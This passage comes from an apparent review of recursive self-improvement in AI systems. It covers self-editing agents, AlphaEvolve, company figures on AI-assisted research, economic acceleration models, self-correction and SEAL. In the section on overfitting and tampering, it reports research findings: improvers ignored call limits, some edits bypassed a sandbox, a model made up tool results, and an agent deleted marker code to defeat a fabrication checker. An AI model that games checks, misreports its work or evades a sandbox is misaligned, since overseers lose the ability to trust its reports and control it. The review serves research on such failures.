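| STOP | The source code of the improver | Model weights, tasks, scoring functions, number of rounds |
| SICA | Its own codebase, including orchestration code | Model weights, the rule of building on the best version |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's main program, prompts, tools and helper functions | Model weights, benchmark, archive, choice of parents, the model that proposes edits |
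| Hyperagents | The code of the task agent and of the meta-agent | Model weights |
| RRSI | Code, prompts, memory and skills | Model weights |

Zhang and colleagues kept their selection rule fixed to save computing power. They could test a change to the agent on a few dozen tasks, but they would need many rounds of search to tell whether a change to the selection rule helped. They warn that searching for a better rule could require exponentially more computing power.

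### Are improved agents better improvers?

Under the strict definition of recursive self-improvement, an agent has to get better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. The best evidence that this happens comes from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the initial agent made every edit. This version had the same archive and rule for choosing parents as the full system, but scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench and 10 points lower on the Polyglot sample. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the initial agent made the edits. This difference is plausible because an agent that can replace a single passage is less likely to break its own program than one that has to rewrite the whole file.

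The evidence is still only moderate. Ten points on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on this benchmark, averaging 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report a single score for each reduced version. Self-editing alone was also not enough, since the version without the archive edited itself and made almost no progress.

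STOP compared an early and a late improver on five new tasks, and the late one produced better solutions on all five. However, those solutions were short algorithms, not improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues caution that an improver can get better at ordinary tasks without getting better at improving itself.

The recursion is also limited to part of the system. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent gets better at carrying out proposed changes, but o1, which proposes them, stays the same. Neither experiment shows gains growing from round to round, as they would if self-improvement were accelerating.

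### Comparison with ordinary search

A fixed program can also generate edits, test them and keep the good ones, as AlphaEvolve does when it searches for better algorithms. The version in which the initial agent made every edit works the same way. It achieved more than half of the full system's gain, 19 of 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of 24 on the Polyglot sample, even though the agent making the edits never improved.

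The rest is hard to attribute because the full system cost more than twice as much as the reduced version. The extra money probably went mostly on testing, because more of the full system's edits worked. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and agents that could no longer edit code dropped out after ten tasks. Of the 80 new agents in each run, an estimated 41 went on to all 60 tasks in the full system and 26 in the reduced version, which would have cost about $14,000 and $9,000.

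This partly answers the objection about cost, but nobody spent the remaining $12,000 on the reduced version. Zhang and colleagues note that its progress had slowed early, so more rounds might not have helped much. A stronger comparison would also give both final agents the same amount of computing per task, because an agent that tries each problem several times and picks the best attempt may score higher only because it uses the model more.

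STOP has a similar gap in its comparisons. On the bit-string task, Zelikman and colleagues compared it with a simple program that kept requesting improvements until its budget ran out. This program scored 64.2 per cent, a few points above the original improver. On the five new tasks, they compared the improved version only with the original, so some of its lead may come from using more of the allowed budget.

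### Overfitting and tampering with the score

When agents are selected by testing rather than proof, the one with the highest score is often partly lucky. If 40 agents each had an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the best would score about 64 per cent on average. Real scores vary less, because an agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. To limit the effect, Zhang and colleagues tested the most promising SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The initial agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5 on the full benchmark.

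Answers to particular tasks could also, in theory, leak into an agent's code, because o1's prompt for diagnosing a failed SWE-bench task included the hidden tests that decide whether a solution passes. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs and edits, and the SWE-bench agent's success on Polyglot also suggests that its improvements were general.

STOP produced a more obvious failure when an improver returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000 per cent. This can happen when the code compares every prediction with every label. With 20 of each, there are 400 comparisons, and if half match, the code divides 200 by 20 and gets 1,000 per cent. The same kind of error could inflate a score to a believable 90 per cent, which would be harder to notice.

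Selection can also favour programs that break the rules. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce limits on the number of model calls, improvers that ignored the limits did better, so the search kept them. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for 10,000 edits to an improver that ran code in a restricted environment called a sandbox. In a simple text search, 0.42 per cent of the edits appeared to bypass the sandbox, usually with a comment about efficiency. Adding a warning did not lower the rate.

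The clearest case of tampering comes from a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up the results of a tool it had never used, including reports that all tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they prevented this. The logging code put special markers around real tool use, and a checking program treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of a fake. One agent scored 1.67 through changes such as removing fabricated results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits. It had been told to leave the markers alone, but it deleted the code that added them, so the checking program could no longer detect fabricated results.

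The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and such tampering was more common when they left it visible. This agent could still tamper because the markers that the program depended on were in code it could edit. By score alone, this agent would have ranked first. The archive recorded every edit, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to the deleted lines.

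## AI systems that help build their successors

The broadest definition of self-improvement also covers a model that helps build its successor. At an AI company, the model might write part of a training program, run experiments that compare training methods, or search for a faster algorithm. Engineers use the results to train the next model, which may then do the same work better. Chen and colleagues note that improvement in this kind of loop builds up across systems rather than within one.

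Helping to build a successor differs from rewriting one's own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a successful edit becomes part of the agent that makes later edits. When a model writes better training code, only later models benefit, and only through a new training run, which also needs data, a great deal of computing power and people who decide to start it. The next model would benefit just as much if a person had written the same code. To judge how recursive the loop is, researchers therefore need to know how much the earlier model contributed and whether a better model contributes more.

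### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that searches for better programs and improved the training of the models it runs on. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then builds a prompt from programs in its database, which Google's Gemini models use to modify the code. Gemini Flash, a fast model, generates many ideas, while the more powerful Gemini Pro generates fewer but better ones.

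AlphaEvolve runs each new program, scores it, and adds it to the database only if it is correct and ranks near the top. It also keeps some variety among the programs, for instance in length and complexity, to avoid settling on one approach too early. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the search involves no training on the problem. Gemini's weights therefore stay the same, and progress accumulates in the stored programs.

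One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This suits automatic scoring because a program can check the product and time the calculation. AlphaEvolve sped up an important routine, or kernel, in Gemini by 23 per cent, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. If the kernel now runs 1.23 times as fast, it used to take about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

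Google DeepMind also reports that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that the company was regularly using the system to design its next AI processors, but gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. All of these are Google's own measurements, and people still chose the problems and the evaluators.

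### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AlphaEvolve's contribution is easy to isolate because it works on one well-defined problem at a time. It is harder to measure a model's contribution to a whole company's research. The most detailed public figures come from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic about its Claude models. The last row of the table comes from an index that Anthropic published in September 2026.

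| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3-fold (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | About 52-fold (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
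| How often Claude's next research step was judged better than the researcher's | 51% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 64% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

The 80 per cent figure is the share of lines merged into production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It does not measure Claude's share of the engineering, since people still direct and review much of the work. Anthropic also calls the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

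In the training-code test, Claude must make a program run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a measure of how much faster real-world training would be. The comparison between models is more informative, but it covers only tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score, much like AlphaEvolve's tasks.

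The next-step test examines judgement, which is harder to score. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had another Claude model judge whether the researcher's next step or the tested model's was better. On a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview's 64 per cent on the first set therefore doesn't show that it generally has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

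Anthropic has also had Claude agents run a whole research project on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

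In the September index, Claude can "lead" work that people supervise, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which OpenAI defines as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

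Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, and the companies sell the systems they are measuring. Anthropic was also preparing to go public when it published its essay, as Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune.

### Tests of complete research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran an outside check by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that competent engineering does not guarantee acceptable research.

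In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. AI could still greatly speed up individual tasks. If AI makes half of a 100-day project eight times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project still takes about 56 days, so it is less than twice as fast overall. Anthropic has already encountered this limit, known as Amdahl's law, when human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

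### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop must be for progress to accelerate by itself. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Progress accelerates by itself if efficiency grows at a faster rate as it rises, even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

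Higher efficiency affects later discoveries in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces more capable models that can help with the search. Economists measure such effects as elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1 per cent increase in one quantity raises another by about 0.5 per cent. The condition is

direct effect of efficiency on discovery + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

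The growth rate rises only if the sum exceeds 1, because the efficiency that discoveries add each year must grow faster than efficiency itself. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the loop through AI capability adds 0.3, for a total of 0.7. When efficiency doubles, the amount added each year rises by a factor of 2^0.7 = 1.62. But the base has doubled, so a growth rate of 50 per cent a year falls to about 41 per cent. If the loop through AI capability adds 0.8 instead, the total is 1.2, the amount added each year rises by a factor of 2.30, and the growth rate increases to about 57 per cent.

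Even if AI does all the research, using each system to build the next does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, because improvements may become harder to make, like the points in the earlier example.

### The first estimate

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

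They set the first term to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The index's relation to computing power gives a value of about 6.5, so doubling computing power or efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The second term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to increase research productivity by about 15 per cent.

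Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it has grown by about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To meet the condition for a sustained acceleration, it would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for this, but appear to be getting stronger.

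On the same scale, AlphaEvolve's published contribution to Gemini was small. It was equivalent to using 1 per cent more computing power for training, which would add about 0.06 points, roughly a fifteenth of the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The estimate is very uncertain. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it comes from a poll about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. But the tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate for pretraining alone, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year for the whole training process. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, so 9 per cent would be enough. However, research resources may have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal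 coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

In a note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

### What could interrupt an acceleration

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. If two processes each accounted for half the cost of training, nearly eliminating the cost of one would only double overall efficiency, and further gains would have to come from the other. Some components also have a fixed limit. For example, a kernel that already runs at 50 per cent of the hardware's maximum speed can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which could produce bursts of growth that then fade.

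Experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If better AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of experiments, computing power will limit the self-improvement loop. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

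An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become very good at improving code that can be scored automatically, while progress on work that is harder to measure continues at its old pace.

### Why some expect the loop to close soon

In an Anthropic essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that AI may soon be able to design and develop its own successor. They point out that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. If this continues, AI could complete tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

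Favaro and Clark also argue that most AI research consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. Genewein and colleagues similarly attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. This weakens the objection that AI must produce brilliant ideas before it can speed up research. But someone still has to decide which small changes are worth testing, and Favaro and Clark acknowledge that Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals, though they think this may improve too. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76 per cent, although a Claude model judged the results.

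Economic growth could strengthen the loop further, because more capable AI earns money that companies can spend on computing power. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy with fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors. Growth became infinite, in the mathematical sense, within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation advanced fast enough. The simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start, so it is not evidence about when that will happen.

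In May 2026, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In an August 2025 survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) gave an 8 per cent chance. These forecasts are compatible because an AI system could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

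## What a trained model can change about itself

A model can help build its successor without changing its own weights. In many earlier examples, however, such as STaR and Absolute Zero, a model got better by training on its own output. The fact that a loop using the model's outputs improved the model does not necessarily mean that the model can improve itself.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the loop contained more than the model. In STaR, the model only wrote text, and people, a filter and a fine-tuning program did the rest. If a user asks a finished chatbot to get better at mathematics, it may write an excellent set of practice problems, but its weights stay the same unless a program trains on them. The argument needs four more premises:

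- The model can write to something that persists, such as a file or a set of weights.
- It proposes changes well enough that some of them help.
- Some signal separates the changes that help from those that do harm.
- The system uses the changed version afterwards.

### What fixed weights leave open

The opposite argument is that a deployed model cannot change itself because its weights are fixed. But a system's behaviour depends on more than its weights. Gong and colleagues write the lasting state of an agent as

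S = (B, A, θ)

where B is the computing system it runs on, A is its stored memories, skills, tools and workflows, and θ is the model's parameters. Fixed weights hold only θ constant. An agent that saves a note about a project's unusual test command will act differently next week with the same weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise improved by editing only its scaffold.

A model may even be able to change its weights, θ. Weights are stored in files, and an agent with access to those files and permission to run training jobs can fine-tune a copy. The agent keeps running on the old weights until some program loads the new ones. Whether a model can change its weights therefore depends largely on the permissions people give the surrounding system, which can differ between two deployments of the same model.

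In their survey, Chen and colleagues order changes during deployment by how long they last. A revised answer disappears when the episode ends, a test-time weight update lasts for a session, and changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely.

### Revising an answer

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a loop in which a model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. The prompt for each rewrite includes the earlier drafts and criticism. The loop runs for at most four rounds and can stop earlier if the model finds nothing more to fix. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, pointed out that a formula would be faster, and rewrote the program to use n(n + 1)/2.

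With GPT-4, the share of programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 per cent. On a task that required a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, the score rose from 15 to 45 per cent. Dialogue replies improved even more, from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent, although GPT-4 also judged them. In mathematics, accuracy rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model's failure to detect errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good. The gain exceeded 5 per cent when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

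In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested revision without any such help, which they call intrinsic self-correction. They also repeated an earlier kind of experiment that uses the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | Answer key decides when to stop |
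|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school word problems | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, school word problems | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday multiple choice | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| Llama 2, school word problems | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | Not tested |

The answer key prevents the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, and it also shows which answers are wrong. On a question with five options, guessing twice among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers. That would raise GPT-3.5's multiple-choice score to 87.9 per cent, close to the 89.7 in the table.

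Without the key, revision helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. If a is the initial accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and h the share of right answers that it spoils, the new accuracy is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

A model that starts with 95.5 per cent accuracy and fixes half its errors becomes less accurate overall if it also changes more than 2.4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. A more accurate model must therefore be better at recognising when to leave an answer unchanged.

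Huang and colleagues also found that some of Self-Refine's gains came from a weak first prompt. On the task with required concepts, stating the requirements more clearly in that prompt gave a score of 81.8 per cent without revision, and revision lowered it to 75.1 per cent.

Training can teach a model to revise better. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with a Gemini model whose accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent on its second attempt. Fine-tuning on its successful corrections did not help, and ordinary reward training can teach a model to answer well the first time and then repeat that answer. Their method, SCoRe, therefore trains the second attempt first, while keeping the first attempt close to the original model's, and then trains both with a bonus for improvement between them.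 After this training, accuracy rose by about 4.4 points on the second attempt instead of falling by 11.2. The trained model needs no answer key when it revises, but its training relied on a program that checked its answers.

### Where self-correction stands in 2026

Newer models do benefit from unaided revision on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The largest gains came on SAT, a puzzle in which the model must find true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Finding a solution can be hard, but a model can check one by going through the conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6 to 92.7. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1 per cent of the puzzles.

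On expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, revision looked more like guessing again. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 11 per cent of the questions correctly at first, and kept its correct answer on only 2.5 per cent of all questions. It corrected enough wrong answers to finish at 13.5 per cent, but that gain was not statistically significant. In a word-association game, the same model replaced its clue on about 99 per cent of turns and scored slightly worse.

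Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single answer, but not with several independent answers that used the same amount of computing. The second comparison matters because Huang and colleagues had found that nine answers from a debate between copies of a model reached 83.0 per cent on school word problems, while a simple vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2. Still, the SAT results show that the claim in the 2023 paper's title no longer holds as a general rule.

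*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found gains from correction with and without external help, though the gains were steadier with it. Almost every new refinement system in the survey by Chen and colleagues bases its criticism on something external, such as running code, retrieved documents or a solver.

A more capable model does not necessarily correct a larger share of its own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors. A simpler explanation is that a stronger model solves the easier problems on its first attempt, so the errors left to correct are on harder ones.

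### Learning within a context

A model can also improve by trial and error during a session while its weights stay fixed, if training has prepared it to. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) showed this in *RL²* with a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called a hidden state from one step to the next. One of their tasks was the multi-armed bandit, a set of slot machines that pay out with different unknown probabilities.

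At each step, the network receives its previous action and the resulting reward, updates its hidden state and picks a machine. It keeps the hidden state throughout a trial with one set of machines and loses it when the next trial begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over a whole trial. Because the best machine differs between trials, the network has to try several machines, keep track of the results and settle on a good one rather than memorise one choice. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight updates as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast adaptation.

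With ten machines and 100 pulls, the trained network earned an average reward of 83.5, compared with 49.9 for random choices and 82.4 for UCB1, a standard human-designed algorithm for the problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, while the best human-designed method earned 463.7. The same kind of network matched that method after learning to imitate it, so the limitation was the slow training rather than the network.

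Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, produced a similar ability by imitation. They ran reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and saved each learning history, from the early failures to the later successes. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, then learned to predict each action by minimising

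− Σ log P(action at step t | history before t, current observation)

The source algorithm improved over each history, so to predict the algorithm's next action, the transformer has to infer how good the algorithm has become and what a slightly better version would do. The history has to span several episodes for the improvement to be visible.

In one test environment, an agent had 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a nine-by-nine room. It knew its own position but could locate the goal only through the reward. After training, the transformer could improve on new tasks of this kind by adding its own attempts to its context. On bandit problems, a transformer trained only on expert play did poorly by comparison. Laskin and colleagues report that their transformer needed less experience to learn than the algorithm it had imitated.

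In both methods, the agent improves at the task but not at learning, because its learning procedure is in weights fixed by earlier training. Clearing the context or hidden state erases whatever the agent has learned. People also chose the range of tasks for which the procedure works.

### Memory files and temporary weight changes

An agent can make such learning last by saving notes to a file. Gong and colleagues cite Reflexion, Voyager and Agent Workflow Memory as systems that store written reflections, skills and workflows. In terms of the four premises, the agent has write access, and later sessions read what it wrote. The signal is often the weak point, because an agent can save a lesson without checking that it is true.

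A lesson can also be correct where the agent learned it and harmful elsewhere. Suppose an agent on a test machine finds that deleting and recreating a database fixes a failed update. If it stores the fix without noting that the data was disposable, a later session might delete a customer's records. Gong and colleagues point out that summarising experience can remove such conditions, and that deleting the original memory may not help if the agent has already built other skills on it. They cite EAL-Bench, a benchmark that links false memories of having permission to unauthorised actions. A system called MemTX separates writing a memory from accepting it as true, and records where the memory came from.

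Test-time training temporarily updates a model's weights during use. Akyürek and colleagues applied it to ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. Their program rotates, flips and otherwise varies the example grids to create more training data, fine-tunes the model on that data, and then has it attempt the test grid. The training signal is reliable because the examples come with correct answers.

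Such updates often use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that a program can add to the model and later remove. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 32 has 2 × 4,096 × 32 weights, about 1.6 per cent as many as the layer itself. In Akyürek and colleagues' method, people chose the variations and the training settings, and the next step is to let the model choose them.

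### SEAL's two loops

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write material for its own weight updates. They call this material a self-edit and the method SEAL. In the main experiment, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications so that it can later answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

The inner loop makes one update. A fine-tuning program trains an adapter on the self-edit, turning the weights θ into

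θ′ = SFT(θ, self-edit)

where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five, and the program fine-tunes a separate copy on each and tests it on questions about the passage. It keeps the self-edit that led to the highest accuracy and fine-tunes the model to write more like it. This is the ReST-EM method from the earlier section on self-training. Zweiger and colleagues tried PPO and GRPO too, but found them unstable.

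After two rounds of the outer loop, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was tested on 974 questions about 200 new passages. The table shows percentage accuracy without the passage in the prompt.

| Material for the weight update | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and implications by the original model | 39.7 | 41.0 |
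| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications by SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Rewriting the passage helped even before the outer loop, which added 7.3 points with single passages and 2.8 with all of them together. SEAL beat GPT-4.1 by only about seven questions on single passages, so the two are effectively tied. Asking for longer self-edits also helped, so much of what the model learned may have been to write in more detail, but the outer loop added a similar gain on top of that.

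A second experiment used ARC puzzles and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Each self-edit specified which of four kinds of data variation to use, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which tokens counted in the loss. After training, 72.5 per cent of the self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before training. Without a weight update, the model gave no correct answers.

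These percentages are based on 40 self-edits for eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues chose because a good configuration could solve them. A single human-written configuration solved all eight, so the model could have succeeded by learning one good group of settings, without working out what each puzzle needed.

SEAL also gradually forgot earlier passages as Zweiger and colleagues updated it on new ones, though its accuracy on the earlier passages did not collapse completely. The training had not rewarded the model for retaining older material. Testing a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to fine-tune and test a copy of the model, and one round of the outer loop required 750 such tests.

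The method also needs questions and answers for every passage during the outer loop. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. This would remove the need for supplied questions but bring back the problems of a model that grades itself.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. In practice, SEAL's model supplies data and settings to an update procedure that people fixed in advance. The outer loop adds a recursive element by making the model better at improving itself, but the gains shrank after two rounds.

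### Whether a model knows enough about itself

SEAL's model writes self-edits without access to its weights, because they are far too large to fit in a prompt. The outer loop relies on trial and error instead of self-knowledge. To direct its own changes without such trials, a model would need to identify what it lacks and predict how a change would affect it.

In a July 2026 paper on self-reference, Zhang and colleagues argue that introspection, the ability to simulate and evaluate one's own operation, may be necessary for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below some critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. He concluded that a machine that reproduces itself needs two parts, one that builds and one that holds a description of the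 whole.

A program can have this structure without circularity. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. It stores a template of itself as text, then prints the template with a quoted copy of the same text inside it. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises this. For any computable procedure g that takes a program's code and an input, there is a program e such that

e(input) = g(code of e, input)

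If g simulates the code it receives and tests modifications to it, then e simulates its own code and tests modifications to that. Zhang and colleagues use such a construction to design self-improving programs. They prove that their design is equivalent, in a specific sense, to the Gödel machine, and that no general method can always decide whether a change is an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues review experiments and conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models show some ability to monitor themselves, but the evidence does not show that they have complete access to their own structure. Possible obstacles include incomplete self-access, limited computational depth and the one-way flow of information through the network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion is an assessment of the architecture and does not follow from Kleene's theorem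 alone.

The condition applies only to the part of the system being improved. For an agent that edits its scaffold, that part is ordinary code, which the agent can read in full. For a bare model, it includes the weights, and even a complete copy of them would not show which ones to change. Complete self-knowledge isn't necessary for useful changes, since the Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL both found some by testing.

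Other evidence suggests that a model's statements about itself are unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six models, found that a model's explanation of an error can fail to match its accuracy and confidence on the same task in other sessions. A model could therefore give a plausible reason for a failure and propose a fix for the wrong problem.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found that how an error is presented affects whether a model points it out. They placed a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they also repeated the statement word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights never rejected the statement when it appeared only in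 the model's own reasoning, but rejected it in 86.7 per cent of cases when it also appeared as a memory entry.

This suggests that models can recognise some errors they would otherwise not mention. But each result comes from 30 problems, and setting the statement apart without labelling its source produced part of the effect. The labels also did not improve the final answers, because the models often worked out the right answer without commenting on the false step.

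Researchers disagree about which part of self-correction fails. *The Self-Correction Illusion* cites experiments by Tyen and colleagues in which models could repair an error when given its location but could not find it themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Qu and colleagues in which models often failed to repair errors even when they had the location.

A model can also influence its later weights without any information about them, because a policy's behaviour during training affects the data it learns from.

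### Five systems compared

The table applies the four questions from the first section to systems with increasing reach. The entry for an agent that edits its scaffold assumes a setup like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

| System | What changes | Where the signal comes from | Who or what applies the change | Does it persist and make later improvement easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model without memory or tools | The answer and the context | The user's replies and the model's own criticism | The model, by writing more text | No. The change ends with the conversation |
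| Agent with memory | Stored notes, skills and workflows | Results of its actions, or its own judgement | The agent writes the files, and the scaffold loads them later | It persists until someone or something removes it. Good notes can help later work, and bad ones can spread errors |
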